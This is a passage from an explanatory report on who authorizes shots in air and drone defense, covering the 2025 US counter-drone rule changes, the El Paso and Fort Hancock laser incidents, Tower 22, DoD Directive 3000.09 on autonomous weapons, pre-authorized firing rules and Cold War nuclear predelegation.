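This approval chain covers the weapon and the place, not each shot. It can take months without reducing the time available to decide on a shot, provided that it ends before the drone arrives. Otherwise, the base has no approved way to respond, however quickly its commander decides. Military Times' *Bureaucratic confusion leaves DOD sites exposed to drones, DOD IG says* (2026) reports that wargames run by an Army office and the RAND Corporation had also found a patchwork of policies, which gives the inspector general's finding separate support.

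#### The changes of December 2025

On December 8, the Secretary of Defense, whose department is now also called the Department of War, signed new guidance. On December 18, the President signed a defense act that amended Section 130i. The table compares both changes with the earlier rules.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Where may a base act? | Up to the fence | Beyond it as well |
| Is watching a base a threat? | Not explicitly | Yes, if the surveillance is unauthorized and the facility is designated |
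| Who decides which sites are covered? | The services, though the Pentagon kept its own list | The service secretaries, who may delegate to the service chiefs |
| Who may operate the equipment? | Troops and civilian employees | Trained contractors too |

The official announcement, the Department of War's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland*, adds that commanders may judge a threat from the "totality of circumstances" and may share tracks with other departments. Commanders had 60 days to write procedures for their own bases. The change on contractors fixed a problem that Navy officials had described to the inspector general. The law covered one of their sites, but the site's guards were contractors, who could not legally use the equipment.

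Under these rules, Langley's commander could have treated repeated flights over the F-22s as surveillance, and therefore as a threat, without proof that the drones were armed. He would still have needed a weapon that was safe to use over a town, and the guidance may not have removed every contradiction. According to the Department of Defense, it replaced about ten memoranda, but the inspector general's call for a single consolidated policy was still open in January 2026.

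At the same time, Congress gave state and local authorities new powers to stop drones that credibly threaten certain sites and events, as the White House's *Protecting America's Airspace* (2025) describes. These authorities can now act without waiting for a federal team, but this also increases the number of people who could fire at something that belongs to someone else.

### El Paso and Fort Hancock

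Within three months, two incidents near the Mexican border in Texas tested the new arrangements. The weapon in both was a 20-kilowatt laser on an Army vehicle.

The Pentagon had lent an anti-drone laser to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which used it near Fort Bliss, a base next to El Paso's airport. The FAA and the Pentagon disagreed over whether the laser was safe near airliners. They planned to meet about this later that month, according to Military Times' *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace* (2026). The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, then ordered the airspace closed for ten days without telling the White House, the Pentagon or Homeland Security, according to sources quoted in CBS News' *Airspace closure followed spat over drone-related tests and party balloon shoot-down*. The FAA lifted the order within hours, after airlines had canceled 14 flights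 and some medical flights had diverted.

Officials first explained the closure as a response to drones flown by a Mexican cartel. Several of CBS's sources said that the laser had shot down a party balloon, although one official said that it had disabled at least one cartel drone that week. In *‘Our heads are exploding’*, Funk and Toropin (2026) report for the Associated Press that the laser hit nothing. Reuters' *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico* dates the closure to February 18, but other outlets were already reporting it on February 12, so February 11 is right.

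In the Senate, Pentagon official Mark Ditlevson argued that the law required his department to coordinate with the FAA but not to get its approval. Roll Call's *Senators question Pentagon official over El Paso airspace closure* (2026) reports that he cited 14 months of shared technical data and said the FAA had notice before the laser fired. Senator Tim Kaine replied that the notice reportedly came only minutes before, and Senator Jack Reed said coordination had plainly failed.

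The law's text supports Ditlevson on the narrow legal point. The Pentagon must coordinate with the FAA before implementing the law in ways that might affect aviation, and if the Secretary of Transportation objects that civil aviation would suffer, the Pentagon must consult him about reducing the harm. Neither requirement gives the FAA or the Secretary a veto. But the law leaves the FAA's own powers intact, including the power to close airspace. Because the FAA could not stop the laser from firing, it closed the airspace to airliners. Giving the FAA a formal vote on each shot would have been a poor remedy, because the dispute was about the laser's safety in general, which nothing about a particular drone could have settled.

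On February 26 the military used the same type of laser near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles to the southeast, against a "seemingly threatening" drone inside military airspace. The drone belonged to CBP. The FAA closed a smaller area, and no commercial flights were affected.

The shooters had the legal power to fire and used it on a drone flown by their own partners in the border operation, so slow approval was not the problem. CBP could have identified the drone at once, but a second soldier looking at the same display probably could not have. The number of drones in the area makes such errors likely. Funk and Toropin cite official figures of more than 27,000 drones detected near the southern border in the last half of 2024, or nearly 150 a day. If most were harmless and crews wrongly judged 1% of those to be threats, they would make about one mistake a day.

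#### A unanimous vote of machines

The FAA and the Pentagon tested the laser in New Mexico in early March, including on the fuselage of a Boeing 767, and signed a safety agreement on April 10. They concluded that the automatic shutoff reliably prevents unsafe firing and that, even if the shutoff failed, the beam could not do catastrophic damage to an airliner.

Military Times' *US military eyes high-energy 'laser dome' for domestic air defense* (2026) quotes a company post in which an executive of AV, the laser's maker, describes that shutoff as a set of votes. When the operator presses the button, the system runs checks, such as whether the beam points away from protected zones, whether the system has a proper lock, and whether its parts are working. It blocks the shot if any check fails.

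This works like a quorum in which everyone must agree, and it shows that adding votes does not in itself make a quorum slow, since software can run many checks in far less time than a person needs to read a display. As with people, requiring every vote blocks some good shots, about 5% if five independent checks each wrongly refuse 1% of the time. The listed checks cover where the beam goes and whether the laser works, but not who owns the target, so all of them could have approved the shot at the CBP drone.

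By September the military was reporting that the border laser had taken down 11 drones in less than two weeks while drone activity fell by 75%, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. These are the military's own figures over a short period, and cartels may have flown their drones elsewhere.

In November 2026 five departments agreed on a common process for testing and deploying counter-drone equipment. DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) reports that the FAA will quickly assess each proposed system, share any data that shows a danger, and still be able to restrict airspace if it wants more protection. The departments have not published the agreement, so it is unclear what happens when they disagree, which was the problem in El Paso.

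### Four minutes at Tower 22

Tower 22 was a small American outpost in Jordan, near the borders with Syria and Iraq. On January 28, 2024, an attack drone hit its living quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The earliest explanation, reported in the Associated Press' *Preliminary probe suggests drone that killed troops in Jordan was confused*, was that the defenders might have mistaken the drone for an American one due back at the same time and let it through.

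The Army's inquiry gives a somewhat different account. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the report, though the Army withheld more than half of its 4,500 pages. Just after 4 a.m. the operations center received a warning that militias were discussing a drone attack. At 5:30 the crew were watching an American drone finish its flight. A minute later their screen showed an unknown object approaching from the south, but the crew kept watching the American drone, and kept their best camera on it, as it landed. The attack drone struck at 5:35.

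So the crew seem to have missed the attacking drone more because the returning drone distracted them than because they mistook one for the other. They told investigators that they had not seen a drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too distant to matter. Their radar could not classify what it detected. The inquiry blamed them for failing to question or assess the unknown track. This is closer to the Stark, where nobody recognized that there was a decision to make, than to the Patriot shootdowns. Tower 22 also fits awkwardly with Gopalaswamy and Dant's argument that the failures at Langley, Tower 22 and the Red Sea all came after detection, because detection was incomplete when nobody examined what the radar showed.

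At Tower 22, apparently nobody began to judge the target, although four minutes would have been enough even for a chain of three people. In the earlier model, such a chain finishes within that time in more than 99.9% of cases.

Rules and rank played a part. An attack was most likely during the night shift, yet an enlisted leader ran it instead of an officer, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions." Roles in the operations center were unclear, and its drills were inadequate. The crew also had no gun or missile to fire, because the base had only electronic systems for jamming drones or diverting them. Four months earlier, Army Central, the command above it, had refused a request for a system that could shoot drones down, because the only one available was needed for training in the United States.

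The most useful decision open to the crew was to order everyone to take cover. People lose some sleep over a false alarm but can die without a real one, so even a small chance of attack justifies sounding the alarm. No one should need a superior's consent to do that, and a machine could do it. Gopalaswamy and Dant point to Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can set off public warnings within seconds without anyone's approval because officials wrote and rehearsed the rules beforehand. After the attack, the Army cut night shifts from 12 hours to eight, assigned more leaders to the base and trained its crews more.

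### Poland and its neighbors

On the night of September 9–10, 2025, Russian drones flew into Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Prime Minister Donald Tusk reported 19 violations of Polish airspace and said that Polish and allied aircraft had shot down up to four of the drones. The military's operational commander, a general, was in charge of the response, so the pilots did not have to wait for ministers to meet. The pilots left most of the drones alone and, according to the authorities, fired on those that posed a threat, which means someone was still deciding which drones to shoot.

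Two weeks later, Lithuania's parliament amended the law to broaden the army's power to shoot down drones that violate the country's airspace. Previously, the army had needed grounds to think that a drone was dangerous. It no longer has to make the hardest judgment, what the drone is for, in the final minutes. However, the broader power may also cover stray or civilian drones.

Germany started with a stricter separation between police and military roles. Police deal with dangers in peacetime, and soldiers help at their request. In late 2025 the cabinet backed a bill that would let soldiers use weapons against drones when helping the police, but the police would still have to request them first. A request can go through while a drone circles an airport for an hour, but if a drone is crossing the runway at 50 m/s, the police must have made the request before it appeared.

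The American reform resembles Lithuania's more than Germany's, since the American and Lithuanian reforms both let a military commander act alone in more circumstances. Poland's case suggests that this wider authority does not necessarily lead commanders to fire at everything.

### Delays from physics and delays from rules

The cases divide fairly clearly once the time available stands next to what used it up.

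| Case | Time available | What stood in the way | Could rules have settled it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Udeid | About 2 min | Missile flight time | Only who may fire, and at what |
| Mass drone raid on Ukraine | Hours of flight, far less per drone near the target | Number of targets | Partly, by dividing sectors among crews |
| Langley | 17 nights | Unclear authority, and no safe weapon | Authority yes, weapon no |
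| El Paso | Months | Dispute over the laser's safety | Yes |
| Fort Hancock | Not reported | Nobody recognized a friendly drone | Yes, by sharing flight plans |
| Tower 22 | About 4 min | Divided attention, unclear roles, few defenses | Roles and alarms yes, equipment no |

In the two raids, changing the approval process would not have slowed the missiles or reduced the number of drones. In the drone incursions, most of the time was lost before anything took off, because lists did not match, packages were waiting for signatures and nobody had tested a safety question. El Paso is the clearest example. The FAA and the Pentagon had exchanged data for 14 months without agreeing, but after the closure they ran the test and signed an agreement in about two months.

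## Rules written in advance in place of approval at the moment

Three officers can agree the evening before on what kind of shot a crew may take, even though they can seldom agree on a particular shot within 12 seconds. Armed forces already divide the decision this way. By the time a missile appears, senior officials have approved the weapon, commanders have written rules for using it, and someone has told the crew which targets it may fire at without asking. The table lists these decisions and their approximate times, from the furthest removed from firing to the closest.

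| Decision | Who usually makes it | How long before the shot | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before fielding | Senior officials | Months or years | Whether the force may have the weapon, and for what use |
| Rules of engagement | Senior commanders, under political direction | Days to months | When a crew may use force at all |
| Weapons control status | Air defense commander or a delegate | Minutes to days | Which targets crews may fire at without asking |
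| Hostile criteria | Air defense commander | Hours to weeks | What evidence makes a track hostile |
| Switching on automatic mode | A commander or the crew, depending on the system | Seconds to days | Whether the computer may fire by itself |
| Stopping a shot | Operator or a superior | Seconds | Whether this shot goes ahead |

### Review of the weapon before anyone uses it

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on weapons that can fire without a person's decision. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class or type of target.

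Suppose a commander sees 40 drones approaching and approves fire on all of them. The commander has selected a specific group, so the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if the computer times each shot. If the commander approves fire on anything faster than 250 m/s and the computer selects the targets, the weapon is autonomous. If a crew fires by hand under that same permission, the weapon is semi-autonomous, because a person selects each target.

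An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research for development and the under secretary for acquisition for fielding. All three must agree, which can work because nobody needs the answer in seconds. They check, for example, that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or ask the operator if it can't. In cases of urgent military need, any of them may ask the deputy secretary to waive the review, which would leave the decision to one person.

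Much of air defense is exempt from this review. The review does not apply to operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and vehicles, or installations with people in them, against "time-critical or saturation attacks." The exemption appears to cover Phalanx on a warship and a Patriot battery firing automatically at ballistic missiles aimed at an air base. The targets must be "materiel." The directive leaves the definition of that word to the Pentagon's dictionary, so its text doesn't settle whether a crewed fighter counts. An exempt weapon still needs testing, trained operators and a legal review, and somebody must record why it is exempt.

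The exemption is reasonable given the short decision time, but it relies on human supervision when supervision is hardest. The directive requires that operators be able to step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur," but sets no limit in seconds or losses. In the earlier model, one person with a veto and 12 seconds failed to stop 59% of bad shots. If losing one friendly aircraft is unacceptable, many operators could not meet the standard. They could meet it more easily if it only requires them to prevent further wrong shots after the first.

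It is hard to tell how much effect the senior review has had. According to Breaking Defense, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019, seven years after the policy began, that no weapon had yet needed the review. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that after the 2023 revision, the Pentagon would not discuss which systems had gone through the review.

The department has also been trying to speed up reviews of counter-drone equipment. A memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026, calls for legal reviews within 10 days and lets officials issue temporary approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that Hegseth also tells commanders in it to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*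 (Vincent, 2026) reports that he reissued the memorandum with corrections in November. The memorandum addresses the long wait for signatures that left some bases without approved equipment, but it doesn't change the rules on when to fire.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09 requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander could exercise that judgment by writing a rule, deciding when to switch on automatic mode, or approving a target.

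This flexibility suits weapons as different as a Phalanx gun and a long-range interceptor, but it makes the requirement hard to enforce. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Officials have added to the confusion. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one as saying that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop." That is true only if switching a weapon on counts as being in the loop, in which case both Patriot's automatic and semi-automatic modes would qualify.

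In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would make the phrase more specific. Operators would need a way to supervise a weapon, end an engagement and take manual control, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The bill would also write the existing senior review into law. Congress had not passed a final version by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

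#### The version in force in December 2026

The text described here dates from January 25, 2023, and was still the latest version in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On June 5, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and yearly reviews after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). In late July, Just Security described the update as pending, and no new version appears to have become public by early December.

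The 2023 text is therefore probably still in force, but the department could have replaced it quietly. In April 2026 the department approved new guidance on choosing military targets and did not announce it. In that guidance, the department foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring," according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

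A rewrite could change the exemption for local defense or the requirement for human judgment. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the order to ask how the department would limit the risks of a rapid update. He also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, according to his office. Shanahan, a veteran of Pentagon policy work, told Breaking Defense that three months was enough time to make modest changes but not to do a sweeping overhaul properly.

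### Orders that reach the crew

American rules of engagement generally allow forces to fire on someone who has committed a hostile act, such as launching a missile, or has shown hostile intent. Intent is harder to judge, and U.S. captains in the Persian Gulf had to judge it after the attack on the Stark.

The weapons control status turns these general rules into a standing order for the air battle:

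| Status | Track identified as hostile | Unidentified track | Track identified as friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | May fire | May fire | May not fire |
| Tight | May fire | May not fire | May not fire |
| Hold | Only in self-defense or on a specific order | Only in self-defense or on a specific order | May not fire |

A commander can set different statuses for different kinds of target, such as free for ballistic missiles and tight for aircraft. Crews normally keep the right to defend themselves under all three statuses, but the order that followed the 2003 shootdowns removed that right from Patriot batteries.

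The choice between tight and free determines whether a crew may fire at tracks it can't identify. Suppose a battery sees 20 such tracks in one night, of which 4 are enemy missiles and 16 are friendly aircraft with faulty equipment. Under tight, the crew lets all 4 missiles pass unless it can fire in self-defense. Under free, it may fire at all 20 tracks, including the 16 friendly aircraft. By the earlier comparison of harms, free is the better order only if letting a missile through is more than four times as bad as shooting at a friendly aircraft. A commander who changes the status makes that judgment for every unidentified track at once.

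Hostile criteria are the tests for calling a track hostile. Some concern what an aircraft does, such as attacking friendly forces. Others concern how it looks on radar, such as its speed, altitude and heading, whether it stays in a safe corridor, and whether it answers IFF. Under weapons tight, these tests in effect determine what gets shot at, because crews may fire at a track once it is labeled hostile. Whoever wrote the criteria can therefore determine the outcome, even when the commander is careful. The Tornado's crew died because their aircraft matched criteria that were written long before the flight and were broad enough to cover missiles from around the world.

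In automatic mode, where Aegis relies on its doctrine statements, people keep only the power to stop a shot. States that have joined the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. This duty protects an airliner mistaken for a military target only if someone notices the error in time. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it.

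### A rule for one sector and two hours

Suppose a Patriot battery is defending an air base and its commanders expect a cruise missile attack from the northwest. At 01:00 they consider this order:

*Between 02:00 and 04:00, the battery may fire at any track between bearings 300° and 360° that is faster than 250 m/s and has not answered an IFF query. It may launch no more than six interceptors.*

American doctrine would leave this decision to one designated commander, but three officers could share it. One might be an airspace manager, who would know which friendly and civilian flights are due. An intelligence officer would know which missiles the enemy has and how fast they fly, and an air defense officer would know which errors the battery's radar and software tend to make. Each would bring different information, unlike three people watching the same track.

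They also have an hour. If each needs 10 minutes on average, and delays follow the same pattern as in the earlier model, they are far more likely to finish in time than with a single shot.

| Who must approve | A shot, within 12 s | This order, within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of three | 43% | Over 99.9% |
| All three, at the same time | 9% | 99% |
| Chain of three | 2% | 94% |

With so much time, a two-of-three vote is the wrong choice, because an airspace officer who knows that a friendly flight will cross the sector at 03:00 could be outvoted by two colleagues who don't. Requiring all three to agree prevents this. The usual drawback of unanimity, that one refusal at the moment of firing loses the shot, matters much less here. An officer who refuses at 01:15 can explain why, and the others can narrow the sector or raise the minimum speed.

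The battery's night might then go as follows. The crew is firing by hand, and every track is inside the sector.

| Time | Track | Does the order cover it? | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Missile, 300 m/s, no IFF reply | Yes | Fires two interceptors, leaving four |
| 02:40 | Airliner, 230 m/s, no IFF reply | No, too slow | Holds fire and reports it |
| 03:05 | Friendly fighter, 270 m/s, broken transponder | Yes | Hears the pilot on the radio and holds fire |
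| 03:10 | Attack drone, 50 m/s, no IFF reply | No, too slow | Asks headquarters for permission |
| 03:20 | Five missiles, 300 m/s, no IFF reply | Yes, for four more launches | Fires the last four interceptors |

The crew may still choose which missile to engage first and how many interceptors to use on each. At 03:20, if each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, firing one at each of four missiles lets 1.8 of the five through on average, while firing two at each of two lets 3.1 through. The crew may also refuse to fire or abort an interceptor in flight, but it may not widen the sector, lower the speed or add a seventh launch.

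The order ends with the sixth launch, so at 03:20 the crew needs new permission to engage the fifth missile unless it can claim self-defense. With fewer launches, the order would end at 04:00. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to complete their engagements within the intended time, so on a strict reading an interceptor that flies for 14 seconds should launch by 03:59:46. Headquarters could also let any one of the three approvers cancel the order early, for example after learning that a friendly flight has changed its route.

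The same order would be much more dangerous in automatic mode, because at 03:05 the computer would fire at the friendly fighter unless somebody stopped it in time. The approvers should therefore decide separately whether the permission covers automatic fire or only shots fired manually.

### What the approvers give up

At 01:00 the three officers accepted a description that they expected few friendly aircraft to match, but they never judged that fighter itself. It is easy to underestimate how many friendly aircraft will match a description. Suppose that 2% of friendly flights in this sector have a broken transponder and 1% fly faster than 250 m/s. If the two are unrelated, one flight in 5,000 meets both conditions. But combat damage can break a transponder and also make a pilot hurry home. If a fifth of the aircraft with broken transponders fly that fast, one flight in 250 meets both, 20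 times as many.

The officers could test the order against recordings of past flights, though this would be better at finding a badly drafted order than at proving a good one safe. If the order picked out none of 41,000 recorded friendly flights, the number that the coalition flew in Iraq in 2003, the true rate of mistakes could still be as high as one in about 13,700 at the 95% confidence level. Patriot's actual rate of mistaken engagements in that war was lower, about one in 20,500 flights, and those engagements killed three people.

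Conditions can also change after the officers sign. The cruiser Gettysburg's IFF failed an average of 11 times a day in the week before it fired on two American jets. If such failures come at random, the chance of at least one in any two hours is about 60%. An order in force for two hours that relies on a missing IFF reply would more likely than not cover a period when a missing reply is weak evidence about the aircraft. An approver asked just before the shot might know about the fault, but one who signed two hours earlier would have to hear about it and withdraw consent.

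Shared power can be undone completely if one person controls activation. Three officers may approve the order while one person enters it into the computer and switches on automatic mode. If that person types 150 m/s instead of 250, the battery may fire at aircraft the officers meant to exclude. If he can switch on automatic mode without their approval, the quorum is only an instruction he can disobey, like the rule the Iranian operator broke when he fired at Flight 752. He can also overrule all three officers by refusing to switch it on.

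### The dispute over meaningful human control

Critics of automated weapons often ask for "meaningful human control," a phrase the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Bode and Watts argue that human control in air defense has become meaningless, both because the systems are too fast and complex for operators to deliberate and because each task that passes to the computer leaves operators less to decide. Bode and Watts think militaries have come to accept this without openly debating whether it is appropriate, and they worry that this reduced control will become the standard for other weapons.

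Bode and Watts propose three conditions for meaningful control over targeting. The operator must understand how the system picks targets and where it goes wrong, understand the situation, and be able to question the computer's choice. The operator should also be able to abort. They consider control at the point of use decisive, so they would not accept careful design or earlier approval as a substitute.

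Defenders of pre-authorization answer that commanders exercise judgment when they set the limits, with more information and less panic than a crew has in the last seconds. They also point out that not firing can kill people, as it did on the Stark. Directive 3000.09 reflects this view in its definitions, where minimizing failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets."

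The worked order helps show where each side is right. Neither the approvers nor the crew alone meets all three conditions. The air defense officer may understand the computer's weaknesses better at 01:00 than the crew does at 03:05, and has time to question the order, but none of the approvers can see the friendly fighter. The crew can see it, or at least its track, but may have only seconds to question the computer's label.

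The critics' description is convincing when a crew has about 12 seconds, or when a raid leaves 2.5 seconds per target, but less so for a single missile that leaves 57 seconds. Their remedy would also prevent many justified shots in the fastest cases. In the earlier model, only 41% of justified shots were launched when one person had to approve each within 12 seconds. Critics can reply that keeping people in control justifies losing some shots, but the people under attack would bear the harm.

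Defenders of advance rules say that people exercise judgment when they set the limits. This answer holds only if an informed person chose the limits for the situation, and nobody had done that for the Patriot criteria in Iraq. Outsiders usually can't check, because governments keep rules of engagement secret and the Pentagon has said little about its senior reviews. Bode and Watts propose making these practices public, which would help settle the dispute.

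The disagreement has also reached the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In September 2026 the United States and Russia secured the removal of a draft requirement that a person verify each target selected by AI before a strike, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which cites The Washington Post. In missile defense, that requirement would rule out automatic fire when no one has time to verify the target. This is a good reason for an exception like the American one for local defense, but not for dropping the requirement for ground attacks that commanders have hours to plan.

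### Safeguards for a rule written in advance

No experiment described so far compared air defense crews with and without the commonly proposed safeguards. The accidents offer some evidence on how each safeguard might work.

**Single-person stop.** The most direct evidence is on letting any one person halt a shot, and much of it is discouraging. Neither the Patriot operators' power to abort nor the carrier's veto over the Gettysburg saved the aircraft. A stop is still worth having because it takes little time and someone with different information may use it, as the crews of the two jets would have if they had been able to.

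Restarting automatic fire needs more care than stopping it, as the order to ready the launchers showed in the F/A-18 case. A sensible design would let one person stop automatic fire but require two to restart it, and would show both of them the current mode. This would be a problem if somebody stopped it by mistake during an attack, because in the earlier model two people would both agree to restart within 12 seconds only 20% of the time.

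**Separate control of activation.** The evidence is mixed. Standby kept the Patriot launchers from firing, but only until an officer ordered them to ready. The downing of Flight 752 suggests that the separation must be physical, but a lock that depends on headquarters fails if the communications link does. Unlocking the weapons at the start of the two hours and locking them again at the end would avoid most of that risk.

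The F/A-18 case gives some indirect support for expiry times. If automatic mode had switched itself off after a few hours, the order to ready the launchers might have prepared a shot without firing it. Directive 3000.09 also requires limits on time and area, but sets no numbers. One risk is that an order expires before it is renewed. If the three officers start renewing it 30 minutes before it expires, there is only an 86% chance that all three finish in time. Starting an hour before raises the chance to 99%.

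**Shot limits** would not have saved the crews of the Tornado or the F/A-18, because the first engagement killed them. Such limits might have helped over Kuwait. If press accounts are right that one pilot fired three missiles at three American jets, a rule requiring a check after the first shot could have saved the other two jets. The same rule could have prevented the Gettysburg's second launch, which came 40 seconds after the first. A shot limit reduces the damage a bad rule can do, but it also restricts how many attackers the crew can shoot at, as the raid at 03:20 showed. A limit that makes the crew pause and report is therefore safer than one that leaves it unable to fire, if the attack leaves time for the pause.

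**Review afterwards.** Investigations have the best record of finding out what went wrong, as they did in the Vincennes case, but a worse record of getting faults fixed. For example, the Army went to war in 2003 with Patriot's classification errors and IFF problems already known.

Monitoring of newer weapons may be no better. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon projects that use AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Senate committee's draft would create a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If the record also covered shots that crews correctly refused, commanders could compare how often people and computers had been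 right. The draft also gives more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports.

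## Who gives the order in national missile defense

Officers can write the rules for defending one air base, but a president might expect to approve a shot that uses a nuclear warhead or hits another country's rocket. American governments have argued since the 1950s about whether there is time to get that approval.

### Nuclear weapons against Soviet bombers

In the mid-1950s, the United States planned to stop Soviet bombers with nuclear warheads because its missiles and rockets were not accurate enough to hit an aircraft reliably. Time magazine reported that one burst could make two to five cubic miles of sky deadly to a bomber. A sphere of that size has a radius of about 0.8 to 1.1 miles, so a rocket could miss by most of a mile and still bring the bomber down.

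In February 1955, any use of a nuclear weapon still required the president's explicit permission. That month, a panel led by James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the time after bombers were detected would be too short and hectic to get that permission. The panel wanted defenders to attack bombers as soon as the warning system identified them, while they were still far from their targets. It therefore asked for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads," according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). President Eisenhower gave that authority for certain emergencies on April 18, 1956.

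According to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a 1958 analysis by the executive secretary of the National Security Council, commanders could use nuclear weapons against an air attack on the United States and its territories, and in the coastal zones where approaching aircraft had to identify themselves. Censors have removed a third area from the public copy.

General Earle Partridge, who ran continental air defense, told a magazine in 1957 that he could use any weapon he had without asking anyone if a hostile aircraft was in the system. He expected to be consulting people by phone when the weapon went off.

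The argument about time was sound for a bomber that radar detected late. At 250 m/s, a bomber gets 15 km closer every minute, so it would fly another 150 km during a 10-minute call. But the headline of Partridge's interview referred to two hours of warning. In that time, a president could have released the weapons once for the whole raid, though not separately for each bomber.

#### Wider permission, and a different reason for it

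In May 1957 Eisenhower approved a second authorization, which also covered attacks from the sea, the defense of American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. It could not take effect until the Defense Department had written instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and the president had approved them. Fifteen months later the instructions were still drafts. No one missed a shot because of the delay, since this chain approved rules rather than individual shots.

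During the drafting of the 1957 authorization, the State Department raised the political advantage of keeping control with the president, but the secretary of state did not press the point. Under the authorization, the power to use nuclear weapons could go no lower than the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces. An early draft, catalogued by Wellerstein (2020) in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, also required an immediate report to the president after any use.

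Lay found problems in the drafts similar to those in Patriot's classification criteria. The instructions defined an attack as a "major hostile assault," but one of their examples was a single submarine trying to enter an American harbor submerged. They also let a commander assume that an unidentified attacker belonged to the Soviet or Chinese side. Lay asked whether it might come from a Middle Eastern country.

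The later instructions were based partly on a fear that an attack would cut communications. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, addressed to the head of the bomber force, allowed a commander to act only when the urgency "clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president or someone acting in his place. Their *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required another commander to use every available means to find out whether an attack had happened. He could not assume that one had happened until he had established that communications were impossible.

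The Atlantic commander could, after his checks, treat the lack of an answer as evidence of war, whereas the operator of the Iranian battery that shot down Flight 752 had no permission to fire if nobody answered. Treating silence as evidence of war protects against an enemy who destroys Washington first, but it also means that a broken network could contribute to a nuclear strike.

An ally could also help set the rules for firing. In October 1959, the secretary of defense and Secretary of State Herter (1959) proposed extending the air defense permission to the United Kingdom, under engagement rules that both governments had agreed on. Britain would not have had to approve each shot.

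#### A restriction that most of the missiles could not follow

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Joint Chiefs wanted tighter control, so they limited air defenses around Florida to conventional weapons unless a "pattern of actions elsewhere" showed that a wider attack was under way. General John Gerhart, who commanded North American air defense, pointed out that most of his Nike-Hercules missile batteries had no conventional warheads.

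An officer in the Joint Chiefs' war room asked whether this was true. According to the National Security Archive, it mostly was. Thirty-four sites had two conventional warheads each, for a total of 68, fewer than the 72 carried by the one battalion that the Army had sent to Florida. The Joint Chiefs could enforce their restriction in Florida because that battalion had conventional warheads. Elsewhere, years of planning around nuclear weapons had left crews with almost no conventional ones.

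The United States kept nuclear air defense weapons from 1957 to 1986, and none of them exploded by accident with a nuclear yield. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because even if such accidents happened once every ten years on average, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 29 years. No bomber raid ever came, so the advance permission was never used either.

### Safeguard's single release

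Safeguard, whose automatic logic was later used in Patriot, had to stop warheads that arrived much faster than bombers. It had two types of nuclear interceptor. Spartan was meant to destroy warheads in space, and the smaller, faster Sprint those that reached the atmosphere. The Army completed only one site, in North Dakota, near silos that held American ICBMs.

Both interceptors carried nuclear warheads, so only the president, or someone to whom he had delegated the power, could authorize their release. Hawley describes how the computers then took over, but does not say who would have given permission.

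The timing helps explain why a single release made sense. Suppose a Soviet missile took 30 minutes to reach North Dakota, satellites reported it after 3 minutes, and the first Spartan had to launch 7 minutes before impact. That would have left 20 minutes to obtain one decision. Nobody could have approved the Sprint shots one at a time, because a warhead falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute. If ten warheads arrived together, there would have been less than 6 seconds for each decision, before subtracting Sprint's flight time.

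By giving the release, a president would therefore have authorized nuclear explosions and let a computer choose which objects to attack, two decisions he might have preferred to make separately. He could have used the 20 minutes to ask whether the attack was real, but Sprint's targets would not have been known until after he had decided.

### The 1980s dispute over the president's role

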